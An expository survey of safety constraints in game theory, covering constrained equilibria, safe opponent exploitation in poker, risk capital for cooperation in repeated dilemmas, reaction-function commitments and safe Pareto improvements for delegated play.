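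That left open whether finding any equilibrium at all might be easy. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, proved that finding one is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. This is because constraints can force one player to choose each action as often as another does. With suitable payoffs, this cancels the advantage of coordination, so any method for solving the constrained game would also find Nash equilibria in games without constraints. The result holds even for two players.

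Both papers assume that each player always has a safe deviation, whatever the mediator recommends to the others. The 2023 paper requires a deviation that stays within each limit by some margin. The 2025 paper calls its weaker version of the assumption mild, because a player can usually choose a "void action" with no reward and no cost. The assumption is reasonable for an advertiser with a budget, who can stop bidding. It is less reasonable for a car on a motorway, where stopping may be the most dangerous choice. It fails in the two-robot example when one robot goes at full speed.

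The problem is much easier when each player's constraint depends only on its own strategy. The 2023 paper shows that a computer can then find the best equilibrium quickly, and that players can find an approximate equilibrium by learning separately. A worst-case floor is a constraint of this kind, so a designer who accepts its extra caution also gets a game that is easier to solve.

### Keeping a running average safe

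When players meet repeatedly, past rounds also affect which actions are safe. *Approachability with Constraints* (Fournier, Kuperwasser and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent whose payoff in each round consists of several numbers, such as profit and two measures of safety. The agent wants its average payoff to approach a target set A, and after every round the average so far must lie in a permitted region D. This must hold whatever the opponent does.

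If D is convex and does not include its boundary, the agent can succeed exactly when it can approach the part of the target compatible with D while ignoring the constraint along the way, and it also has a safe action, one whose payoff lies in D against every move of the opponent. The agent plays towards the target but switches to the safe action whenever its average nears the boundary. After t rounds, one more round can move the average only by an amount proportional to 1/t, so the agent can always switch in time. It needs the safe action in only about √t of the first t rounds, and the constraint does not change the rate at which the average approaches the target.

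The safe action must yield more than the required safety level. In one counterexample, the agent's average payoff must never fall below 0 and its safe action yields exactly 0, so the agent can't build up a reserve. The first time it tries anything else, it may get −1 and break the limit.

An agent can keep a safe average and still have long runs of bad rounds. An agent that has averaged 0.8 over 900 rounds can get 0 in each of the next 100 and still average 0.72. If a single bad round could kill someone, a limit on the average is the wrong constraint.

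When D is not convex, an action that is safe in the first round may be unsafe in the second. Fournier and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent chooses a row and each payoff has two parts.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T₁** | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| **T₂** | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| **B** | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |

Suppose both averages must stay between 1.6 and 3.4, and at most one of them may exceed 2.4. The target is (2, 2). In the first round only B is safe, since T₁ and T₂ each give a payoff of 1 in one part. But the agent can't keep playing B, because if the opponent plays L and then R, the average after two rounds is (2.5, 2.5), which is outside the permitted region.

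The agent can instead play in blocks of two rounds. It starts each block with B, then plays T₂ if the opponent chose L and T₁ if the opponent chose R. Each block averages exactly (2, 2), and the running average never leaves the region. T₁ and T₂ were both unsafe at the start, but after B one of them is the only safe choice, depending on the opponent's last move.

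## Poker: exploiting weak opponents while keeping a payoff floor

In two-player poker, one player wins what the other loses, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees the agent its security level v, called the value of the game in games of this kind. But such a strategy wins little from a weak opponent. An agent that notices an opponent's mistake, such as folding too often, can earn more by leaving the equilibrium, but a clever opponent can then exploit the agent. Safe opponent exploitation means pursuing this extra reward while keeping the agent's expected payoff at or above a floor.

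The exploitability of a strategy m is the amount by which its guaranteed payoff falls short of v:

exploitability(m) = v − min over b of U(m, b).

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. If the agent may give up an allowance of ρ, its safety aspiration level τ is v − ρ, and its safe set S(ρ) contains every strategy with an exploitability of at most ρ.

### What an allowance buys in matching pennies

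In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The value of the game is 0, and the agent can guarantee it only by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

Suppose the opponent shows heads 70% of the time. If the agent plays heads with probability h, it averages 2h − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2h when the opponent shows tails. Its worst case is the lower of the two, so a floor of −ρ limits h to at most (1 + ρ)/2. The agent's expected reward is

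0.7(2h − 1) + 0.3(1 − 2h) = 0.4(2h − 1),

which is 0.4ρ at the highest permitted h. An agent with an allowance of 0.1 plays heads 55% of the time and earns 0.04 per round. Without a floor it always plays heads and earns 0.4.

Each unit of allowance therefore adds 0.4 units of reward. The possible loss also grows at a constant rate, so the size of the allowance does not affect whether the bet is worth making. If there is a probability w that the opponent has caught on and now always shows tails, the agent averages 0.4ρ(1 − w) − ρw. This is positive for any ρ as long as w is below about 29%.

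In larger games, the first part of the allowance often adds the most reward per unit. When the rock-paper-scissors agent described earlier faces an opponent who always plays rock, each unit of allowance adds 2 units of reward up to ρ = 1/3, and half a unit after that. The rate never rises as the allowance grows, because an agent can mix the best strategies for a small and a large allowance, and the mixture earns the average of their rewards with at most the average of their allowances.

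### From pennies to poker

A poker strategy has to cover every hand the agent might hold and every bet it might face. A player with 100 decision points and two actions at each has 2¹⁰⁰ complete plans, far too many to assign each a probability.

The sequence form, which von Stengel introduced in 1996, instead gives each sequence of the player's own actions a weight equal to the product of those actions' probabilities. Suppose a player holding a king bets 80% of the time and, if the opponent raises, calls half the time. The sequence "bet" has a weight of 0.8, and "bet, then call" has 0.4. The player with 100 decision points needs only 200 of these weights, plus a weight of 1 for the start of the game. At each decision point, the weights of the available actions must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there.

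Let x be the list of the agent's weights, y the opponent's, and A a matrix of payoffs multiplied by the probabilities of the cards. The agent's expected payoff is xᵀAy, which is linear in x when y is fixed. It would not be linear in the agent's action probabilities, because the probabilities of its successive actions in a hand are multiplied together.

This makes S(ρ) a polytope, a region with flat sides, as Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, explains. Each opponent plan y adds one linear condition, xᵀAy ≥ v − ρ. There are too many plans to list, but the duality theorem of linear programming offers a shortcut:

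1. Add one unknown for each decision point of the opponent. It stands for a lower bound on what the agent still gets from there on, weighted by the probability that the agent and the cards allow play to get there.
2. Add one linear inequality for each opponent action, so that no action can leave the agent with less than the bound.
3. Require the bound at the start of the game to be at least v − ρ.

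The constrained best response to a predicted opponent plan ŷ is the x that maximises xᵀAŷ under these conditions. A standard linear program can find this x, and the program's size grows with the number of sequences rather than the number of plans. One of Guo's test games, a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of Texas hold'em, has 5,221 sequences for the agent and 9,721 for the opponent.

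According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), the full two-player game without betting limits has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Programs therefore group similar hands and bets, solve the simplified game and translate the solution back, which gives only an approximate equilibrium. An agent that starts from this approximation has no strategy known to guarantee v, so Jeary and Turrini set the floor at the approximate strategy's worst-case payoff. The agent then always has at least one permitted strategy, but the floor is low if the starting strategy is poor.

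### Which winnings the agent may risk

McCracken and Bowling found a fixed allowance unsatisfactory. A small one wastes opportunities against weak opponents, and a large one lets a strong opponent win every round. Their algorithm adjusts it after each round:

new allowance = old allowance + f(t) + (expected payoff against the opponent's actual move − v).

The allowance grows when the agent does better than v and shrinks when it does worse. The term f(t) is a small advance, shrinking over time, that lets the agent start experimenting. In rock-paper-scissors, f(t) was set to 1/t. The agent's total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of these advances, which is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

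They tested the algorithm on the 24 programs in their tournament that modelled their opponents. It significantly raised the scores of 15 and significantly lowered none. Five of the programs had originally lost on average, and all five made a profit with the algorithm.

Jeary and Turrini object that the guarantee holds only in the limit, while real matches are finite. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) removed this weakness in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. They had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but then disproved this. In Jeary and Turrini's account, the agent risks only what the opponent has given away through mistakes, called gifts. The agent keeps a running total k of these gifts, starting from zero, and never plays a strategy with an exploitability above k.

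Winnings that come from luck don't count toward k. Suppose an agent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin in the first round and, if it wins, risks its winnings by always playing heads in the second. Half the time it wins 1 and then loses it to an opponent who expects the plan, and half the time it loses 1 and then plays safe. It averages −0.5 over the two rounds, although it could have guaranteed 0. A gift does count, because the agent's average profit from it doesn't depend on how the coins fall. If the opponent could also pass, which always pays the agent 0.5, one pass would raise k to 0.5. The agent could then play heads 75% of the time in the next round and still expect at least 0 over the match.

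This strict guarantee rules out some exploitation. In matching pennies, heads and tails do equally well against a fair coin, so an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time gives the agent no gift. Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent would keep tossing a fair coin forever, while McCracken and Bowling's would use its advances to exploit the bias. Poker opponents can give more gifts, since folding the best possible hand loses money against any equilibrium strategy that would have lost money to that hand.

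*Best of Both Worlds* (2025) describes how an agent can keep its total expected loss relative to a safe strategy below a constant, however long the match, and still learn to do almost as well per round as the best fixed strategy. This is possible if the agent sees how each of its actions would have done in every round. Earlier work showed that it is impossible if the agent sees only the result of the action it took and the safe strategy is a single action. The paper proves that an agent with this limited feedback can still achieve both goals if the safe strategy meets a weak condition.

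In poker, the agent also has to estimate the size of a gift after seeing only one line of play. The algorithm assumes that the opponent would have made the choices that hurt the agent most everywhere else, and adds to k only the gift that remains under that assumption. In the version that Jeary and Turrini adapt, the agent sees the opponent's cards after every hand. Because their floor is lower, the agent counts any payoff above its own worst case as a gift, so an opponent who merely fails to find a flaw in the agent's approximate strategy appears to be giving one.

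### Agents that certify their own strategies

Most of these methods get their guarantee from the way they build a strategy. In Li and Huang (2026), *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, the agent instead measures the exploitability of the finished strategy before playing it. It starts from an equilibrium and repeats four steps during a match:

1. It groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group. It flags an action only if the whole confidence interval for its frequency is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
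2. It builds a cautious model in which the opponent deviates by the smallest amount consistent with the data.
3. It solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with weight p at each decision and otherwise plays freely. With p = 0 the result is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a full best response to the model.
4. It computes the most damaging reply to the new strategy in the original game. If the exploitability is above the allowance, the agent discards the strategy and keeps one with a lower p.

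The last step doesn't use the model, so a mistaken model can cost the agent reward but cannot take it below the floor.

Li and Huang tested the agent in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. It played 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, with an allowance of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the opponents made one or two large errors, and the other half made small errors throughout their play. The table shows average gains over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

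| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of all hands, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Modified game with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Modified game with certified p | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Playing a best response half the time earned slightly more than the certified method but exceeded the allowance by a factor of more than thirteen. A best response to a model is an extreme strategy even when the modelled mistakes are tiny, and playing it half the time still leaves half of its exploitability. The modified game avoids this because the opponent can punish extreme play whenever the opponent is free to choose its own actions.

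Fixing p at 0.5 worked nearly as well as certification, so the certificate adds little reward here, but it removes the need to guess a safe p in advance. In another test, a fixed p of 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248. Safety also limited reward, with the certified agent earning only 18% of what a best response to the opponent's true strategy would have earned.

The certificate mattered more against opponents that adapted. One opponent switched to the most damaging reply whenever the agent changed its strategy. The certified agent's worst expected loss was 0.063 chips in a hand, exactly the exploitability it had calculated, while the same agent without an allowance lost 1.79 per hand on average. Another opponent faked a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it. Against this opponent, the certified agent lost 0.009 per hand and the unrestricted one lost 1.25. In 36,000 such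 hands across Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice, the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the solver's rounding error.

However, the allowance renews with every hand, so Li and Huang's agent could lose up to 120 chips in expectation over 800 hands, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent would not fall below the value of the game over the whole match. But Li and Huang's agent can exploit an opponent before it has received any gifts.

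Gathering evidence takes longer than calculating the certificate. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. With a more sensitive detector, the agent exploited one of the 12 slightly flawed opponents within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response, but the situations were so rare that the agent gained nothing in 800 hands. The check took 3 milliseconds in Leduc, after 6.6 seconds to solve the modified game, but it has to search the entire game tree, which is impossible in full-size poker.

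### Learning about hidden cards without breaking the floor

Poker players who fold don't show their cards. An agent that estimates how an opponent plays strong hands from the strong hands it has seen is therefore using a biased sample. Guo expresses the bias as

estimated frequency of a = true frequency of a × P(cards shown after a) / P(cards shown).

The cards are never shown after a fold, so the agent estimates the opponent's folding frequency as zero, however often the opponent folds. More data doesn't correct this error and makes the agent more confident in the estimate.

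Suppose two opponents each face 10,000 bets, holding strong cards half the time and weak cards the other half. The first folds 10% of its strong hands and 70% of its weak ones, while the second folds 40% of each. Both fold 4,000 times, so their public actions look the same. But the first has strong cards in three-quarters of its calls, compared with half for the second, so the agent should bet its middling hands less often against the first.

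To tell them apart, the agent can play so that every hand the opponent doesn't fold goes to a showdown, for example by checking and calling to the end. If it then sees 4,500 strong hands and 1,500 weak ones where it expected 5,000 of each, it can conclude that the opponent folded about 500 strong hands and 3,500 weak ones.

Such probes cost money, because the agent sometimes has to call with a hand it would normally fold. Guo requires every probe to come from S(ρ), so the floor also limits what the agent can learn. He defines the safe observation capacity κ of a situation as the highest probability of reaching it that any strategy in S(ρ) allows, counting only the agent's choices and the cards. Under some technical conditions, the number of hands needed is proportional to

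1 / (κ · π · ε²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here π is the probability that the opponent plays its part in reaching the situation and then doesn't fold, and ε is the margin of error. If κ · π is 0.01, for example, an estimate based on 400 observations takes about 40,000 hands. Guo also proves a matching lower bound, so no cleverer choice of safe probes can do much better.

Capacity rises with the allowance ρ at a constant or falling rate. If no strategy with zero allowance reaches a situation, capacity is proportional to ρ while ρ is small, so halving a small allowance doubles the number of hands needed.

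Guo tested these ideas in the simplified hold'em endgame, with a million hands and an allowance of half the ante per hand. One agent used only public actions. The other two spent 80% of their hands on safe probes. One aimed its probes at random, and the other aimed them at situations where the opponent's public play looked unusual. The table shows the gain each agent could guarantee from its evidence, in antes per hand.

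| Opponent's mistake | Public actions only | Random probes | Targeted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folds too often in the last round | 0.485 | 0.588 | 0.692 |
| Folds too often in the round before | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| Calls wrongly, which showdowns already reveal | 0.232 | 0.294 | 0.297 |

Targeting helped most where folds had hidden the opponent's mistake. Against an opponent whose public actions exactly matched equilibrium play, no amount of public data could raise the guaranteed payoff above −0.065, the floor of the starting strategy. Revealed cards raised it to 0.684 after 100,000 hands and 0.794 after ten million, close to the 0.815 that the best safe strategy could earn.

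These gains depend on the opponent keeping the same strategy throughout the million hands and on a large allowance of half an ante per hand. With an allowance of 0.1, the targeted agent's guaranteed gain against the first opponent fell from 0.692 to 0.271. The floor holds even if the opponent adapts, because it doesn't rely on the evidence.

### Refining a strategy during play

Many strong poker programs first compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then refine it during play for the part of the game they have reached, called a subgame. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that a program can't solve a subgame in isolation when players hold hidden cards. Suppose the opponent bluffs just often enough that the program earns the same by calling as by folding. If the program treats this bluffing rate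 as fixed, it might decide always to fold, and the opponent would then bluff every time.

Safe resolving prevents this by changing the subgame so that the opponent, with each hand it might hold, can either play on or leave with the payoff it would have expected under the blueprint. The agent looks for a strategy that gives the opponent no reason to play on. If it finds one, the opponent cannot gain more than before with any hand. Because the opponent's gains are the agent's losses, the agent's exploitability does not rise. Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player poker, refined its blueprint this way during play.

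Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, used real-time search to exploit opponents as well. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the resulting strategies may not always be safe or increase profits.

### Three or more players

With a third player, one opponent can gain without the agent losing. The example below is from *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026). The agent considers replacing its old action with a new one. Jill can stay or switch, and Ken has no choice. Each cell lists the payoffs of the agent, Jill and Ken.

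| | Jill stays | Jill switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Old action** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **New action** | 0, −1, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

The new action does not lower the agent's payoff as long as Jill stays. But it transfers 1 from Jill to Ken, which gives Jill a reason to switch, and her switching would lower the agent's payoff by 1. The problem is detectable only from Ken's extra payoff, because the most Jill can earn is 0 both before and after the change.

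Pluribus, a program that plays six-player poker at a superhuman level, refines its blueprint without any safety guarantee. Li and Huang prove a conditional one. They measure the best-response gap, which is the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. After a refinement, the gap can exceed the blueprint's gap by at most the sum of four terms:

- the reward the agent could have gained in the subgame against the blueprint opponents but that the blueprint left uncollected
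- the part of this reward that the refined strategy still misses
- the amounts by which the opponents, with their best replies inside the subgame, could exceed their blueprint payoffs
- the most by which the refinement could change the total payoff of all players, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot

The agent can calculate this limit after each refinement and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high. In three-player versions of Leduc and the even simpler Kuhn poker, Li and Huang called a refinement harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. Standard resolving was harmful in 2% of cases in Leduc and 29% in Kuhn poker. Using a tighter version of the limit rejected every harmful refinement and accepted 86% of all refinements in Leduc and 41% in Kuhn poker. With six players, checking a refinement took 27 seconds, while the refinement itself took 170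 minutes.

The theorem applies when only one agent refines its strategy at a time and that agent searches the subgame to the end of the hand. Programs for larger games often stop earlier and estimate the remaining payoffs, so they could miss an opponent's best reply.

A small best-response gap also doesn't guarantee a payoff floor. It means that no player gains much by deviating alone, but an opponent can still hurt the agent with a deviation that gains the opponent nothing, and two opponents can deviate together. Conversely, a refinement can widen the gap without making the agent any less safe. In another of Li and Huang's examples, a two-player game, the opponent can either end the game by taking 1 from the agent or let the agent choose between winning 0 and winning 1. In the blueprint, the opponent lets the agent choose, and the agent picks 0. Switching to 1 leaves the agent's worst case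 at −1 and can only help the agent. Yet the gap rises from 1 to 2, because the opponent would now gain 2 instead of 1 by switching to ending the game immediately.

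## Repeated dilemmas: how much risk cooperation needs

In poker, an agent can earn more than its guarantee only if its opponent makes mistakes. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can earn more by cooperating, but one of them has to take a risk first. The payoffs below, with Ann's listed first, are common in research on the repeated game.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
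| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Tit-for-tat risks one point

Defecting guarantees Ann 1 point a round and no strategy guarantees more, so her security level over n rounds is n. Suppose her safety aspiration level τ is exactly n. If she cooperates with probability p before Bob has ever cooperated, he may defect in that round and every later one, which leaves her an expected total of at most n − p. She therefore can't cooperate first. Once Bob has cooperated while she defected, she is 4 points ahead and can risk cooperating. But if Bob has the same aspiration level, neither ever cooperates, and each earns 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation.

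Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. If Ann plays it, her payoff in each round depends only on Bob's last two moves. (For the first round, count him as having cooperated before.)

| Bob's last move, then his current one | Ann earns | Compared with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | +2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −1 |
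| Defect, cooperate | 5 | +4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 |

Ann loses points relative to the guarantee only when Bob switches from cooperating to defecting. Before he can do that again, he has to switch back, which gains her 4 points. Her total therefore never falls more than 1 below the guarantee, however long the match lasts. With a partner who always cooperates, she earns 3 points a round, so in a match of 100 rounds, lowering τ from 100 to 99 lets her earn 300.

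The trade-off is this favorable only if the partner responds to what Ann does. Against someone who cooperates unconditionally, she would earn 500 by always defecting. The bound also assumes that she makes no mistakes. If 5% of her intended defections come out as cooperation, she loses about 5 more points to a constant defector over 100 rounds.

### Starting with less than a point

Ann may be unwilling to risk a whole point. Roman and colleagues studied how much cooperation she can reach with a smaller allowance, using their idea of risk capital, the amount she is currently allowed to lose. Suppose Bob defects in round 1 and then cooperates in each later round with the probability Ann chose in the round before. If she cooperates with probability a in a given round and he cooperates with probability b, her expected payoff for that round exceeds her guarantee by 4b − a − ab.

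Suppose Ann starts with a capital of 0.01 and stakes all of it. In round 1 she cooperates with probability 0.01 and loses 0.01 on average because Bob defects. In round 2 Bob cooperates with probability 0.01, and Ann, who has nothing left to risk, defects and gains 0.04 on average. She stakes this in round 3 and gets back 0.16 on average in round 4. Her capital quadruples every two rounds, and from round 9 she can always cooperate. Starting with 0.0001 instead delays this by only six rounds.

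Roman and colleagues proved a limit on this growth. Let c be the cost of cooperating with a defector (1 in this game), d the most that a cooperating partner can add to the guarantee (4 in this game), and C = d/c. The probability of cooperating that Ann can afford in one round is at most what she could afford in the round before, plus C times what she could afford in the round before that. (With C = 1, this rule produces the Fibonacci numbers.) An agent that starts with ε can therefore multiply its cooperation by at most

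Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2

per round, which is about 2.56 here. The plan above achieves an average of 2.

With a partner who won't cooperate first, an agent with allowance ε needs about log(1/ε)/log Φ rounds to reach full cooperation. Perfect safety (ε = 0) rules out cooperation with such a partner. For any positive ε, the delay is a fixed number of rounds, which hardly matters in a long match.

This growth depends on the strong assumption that the players can see each other's intended probabilities. Suppose Bob instead copies Ann's actual moves. She cooperates in round 1 in only one match out of a hundred. In the other 99, he defects in round 2, she has no capital left, and both defect to the end. Her average capital still quadruples, but all of the growth comes from a few lucky matches. With a whole point of allowance, she avoids this problem because she can cooperate with certainty in round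 1.

### ARCTIC

Roman and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation (ARCTIC). The agent's belief combines two stories about its opponent. With weight 1 − ε, the opponent will do whatever hurts the agent most. With weight ε, the opponent will become more cooperative if the agent now cooperates at a rate of at least x, and less cooperative otherwise. The agent plays a best response to this mixture and then updates its capital:

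new ε = old ε + (expected payoff − v) / K, up to a maximum of 1,

where v is the security level for one round and K is the range of the payoffs.

The belief limits the agent's risk. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the friendly story can raise a strategy's expected payoff by at most ε above its worst-case payoff. The best response has an expected payoff of at least v, because the maximin strategy does, so the best response guarantees at least v − ε.

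For small games, the best response can be calculated exactly. Suppose the match is long and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. Ann loses 1 point by cooperating now if Bob defects. But if the friendly story is true, her cooperation also leads Bob to cooperate in later rounds. That gives her 3 points a round if she keeps cooperating, or 27 in total after discounting. She cooperates once ε reaches 1/27.

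Ann's capital is then only 5/27, or about 0.19 points, yet she stakes a full point. Roman and colleagues call the algorithm safe based on Ganzfried and Sandholm's work on poker, but that work requires the agent's capital to cover each stake. Ann can end up about 0.8 points below her guarantee, even if she started with nothing. The shortfall doesn't accumulate, because she has to earn it back before she cooperates again.

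For larger games, Roman and colleagues trained neural networks. They made the friendly story true during training by rewarding the opponent for both players' payoffs whenever the agent had recently been cooperative, then moved the trained agent to the ordinary game. The next table shows average scores over 100 rounds. Payoffs run from 0 to 1 per round, and defecting (or hunting hare) guarantees 25 in total. Full cooperation earns 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in Stag Hunt. The "trusting" agent was trained on the friendly story alone.

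| Agent | Dilemma: with its own kind | Dilemma: against a defector | Stag Hunt: with its own kind | Stag Hunt: against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Trusting | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

ARCTIC was the only method that stayed close to the guarantee in both games and still cooperated. But without initial capital, two ARCTIC agents in Stag Hunt earned barely more than the guarantee, because each waited for the other. Initial capital helped a lot and barely lowered the payoff against a defector.

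Even so, tit-for-tat would have done better without any training. With these payoffs it earns 75 against itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 100 against itself in Stag Hunt, and 24.75 against a defector in either game. The case for ARCTIC therefore depends on games where no single move counts as cooperating, which Roman and colleagues didn't test. In such games ARCTIC would still require the security level and some measure of cooperation. It also does nothing to stop a partner who takes most of the gains and leaves the agent just above its guarantee.

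ARCTIC's machine learning is now dated, since it used small networks and a learning algorithm from 2016. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) is a more recent example of research in which agents account for their opponents' learning. Its agents for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have five parameters, which are the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. They can represent tit-for-tat, but learners that pursue only their own reward rarely find a cooperative equilibrium.

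*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) reports that caution during training can destroy cooperation. In a repeated Stag Hunt with an erratic partner, a risk-averse learner ended up hunting hare, a standard learner hunted stag about 63% of the time, and a risk-seeking learner cooperated steadily. The risk-seeking learner gives less weight to noisy signals, which helps with an erratic partner but would be dangerous with one that was exploiting the agent. None of these learners has a payoff floor.

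### Committing to a reply

Ann's risk comes from having to move before she knows what Bob will do. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) removes this problem by letting each player commit to a plan, called a reaction function, that gives a reply to every action the others might take. The players could deposit their plans in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that nobody can change once it is running. The contract then carries out a combination of actions in which each player's action is the reply it promised to the others' actions. If several combinations fit, each player judges the plans by the combination it likes best. In equilibrium, all players like the same combination best, and nobody can gain by submitting a different plan.

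A reaction function R is safe if every reply gives the player at least its security level:

u(R(b), b) ≥ v for every b,

where v is the most the player can guarantee with a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only safe reply to defection is defection, but both replies to cooperation are safe. Matching the other player is therefore a safe plan. If both players submit it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and both players prefer cooperation. Ann can't gain by committing to defect, since Bob's plan would then defect too. Cooperation no longer needs any allowance, because nobody moves first.

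The same plan solves a coordination problem. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The security level is 2. A hunter who commits to matching the other's choice gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other hunts hare, so the plan is safe. If both hunters follow it, they both hunt stag.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that if playing safe is a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, then safe reaction functions can support an equilibrium where no other outcome is better for everyone. For public projects with many contributors, they recommend that each player match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. With three players who can each give up to 10, all three then give 10. If one gives nothing, each of the other two must give half of what the other gives, which is possible only if both give zero,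 so the free rider gains nothing.

Some games have no safe equilibrium of this kind. Gudmundsson and Hougaard give a symmetric example, so the table shows only a player's own payoff.

| Own action | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **y** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **z** | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each player can guarantee 1 by choosing x. The only safe reply to z is x, since the other two replies give 0. A player who commits to z against a safe opponent therefore gets 3. No outcome gives both players 3, so at least one player always wants to switch to z. The safety requirement makes each player's reply to z predictable, and the other player can exploit that.

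The players' plans may also be incompatible. In matching pennies, if each player commits to its best reply, one always matches and the other always differs, so no pair of actions satisfies both plans. The model ranks this below every real outcome but doesn't define what happens, so a safe reaction function offers no protection here unless the contract has a fallback.

### Safe Pareto improvements

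People who delegate a game to AI systems may not know how it should be played, and so may not know which replies to commit to. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, show that these people can sometimes still improve the result through a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the AI systems would have played by default. Each person is therefore guaranteed at least what they would have received without the change, and nobody needs to know that amount in advance.

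In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or yield, with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. Having an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, and by default both representatives raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

The governments instead tell their representatives to choose only between the two unarmed actions and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war.

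| | Default payoffs, with armies | Payoffs without armies | What the representatives are told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives' new game has the same payoffs as the armed one, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, both countries now get 1 instead of −5, and otherwise nothing changes.

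The false payoff in the first row is essential. If the representatives knew that two unarmed demands were harmless, each would always make a demand. Both countries would then get 1, which is worse for a country that would have got 2 by default. Each government must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can achieve this in equilibrium, as long as default play gives each principal at least its security level.

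The argument needs two assumptions about the representatives:

- They never play strictly dominated actions, and deleting these actions does not change how they play the rest.
- They play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names.

The first assumption can fail if the representatives have safety constraints of their own, as in the small game earlier, or if they meet repeatedly or can make further commitments. The second assumption ignores context. People often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and a demand backed by an army may stand out more than one without that backing.

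One principal can sometimes produce a safe improvement alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource managed by the second. The first robot gains by stealing from it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner forbids theft and adjusts the robot's goals so that the rest of the game keeps its structure, the second robot can stop guarding and both owners gain. The second robot's owner then has no reason to retaliate, as they might if an ordinary one-sided commitment left them worse off.

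### Choosing among improvements

Safe improvements that only restrict actions and change goals are rare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, looked for them in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions each. They also tested token games, in which the players first choose between meaningless moves and then carry out the joint action they had agreed on for that combination of moves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies related commitments that others can check after play. The last column below shows how often both players can gain but prefer different improvements.

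| What the principals can agree on | A safe improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain but disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions and changed goals | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| One joint plan | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements far more common, but most of these improvements help only one player. Payments also create more disagreement, because players can argue over any gain they can transfer.

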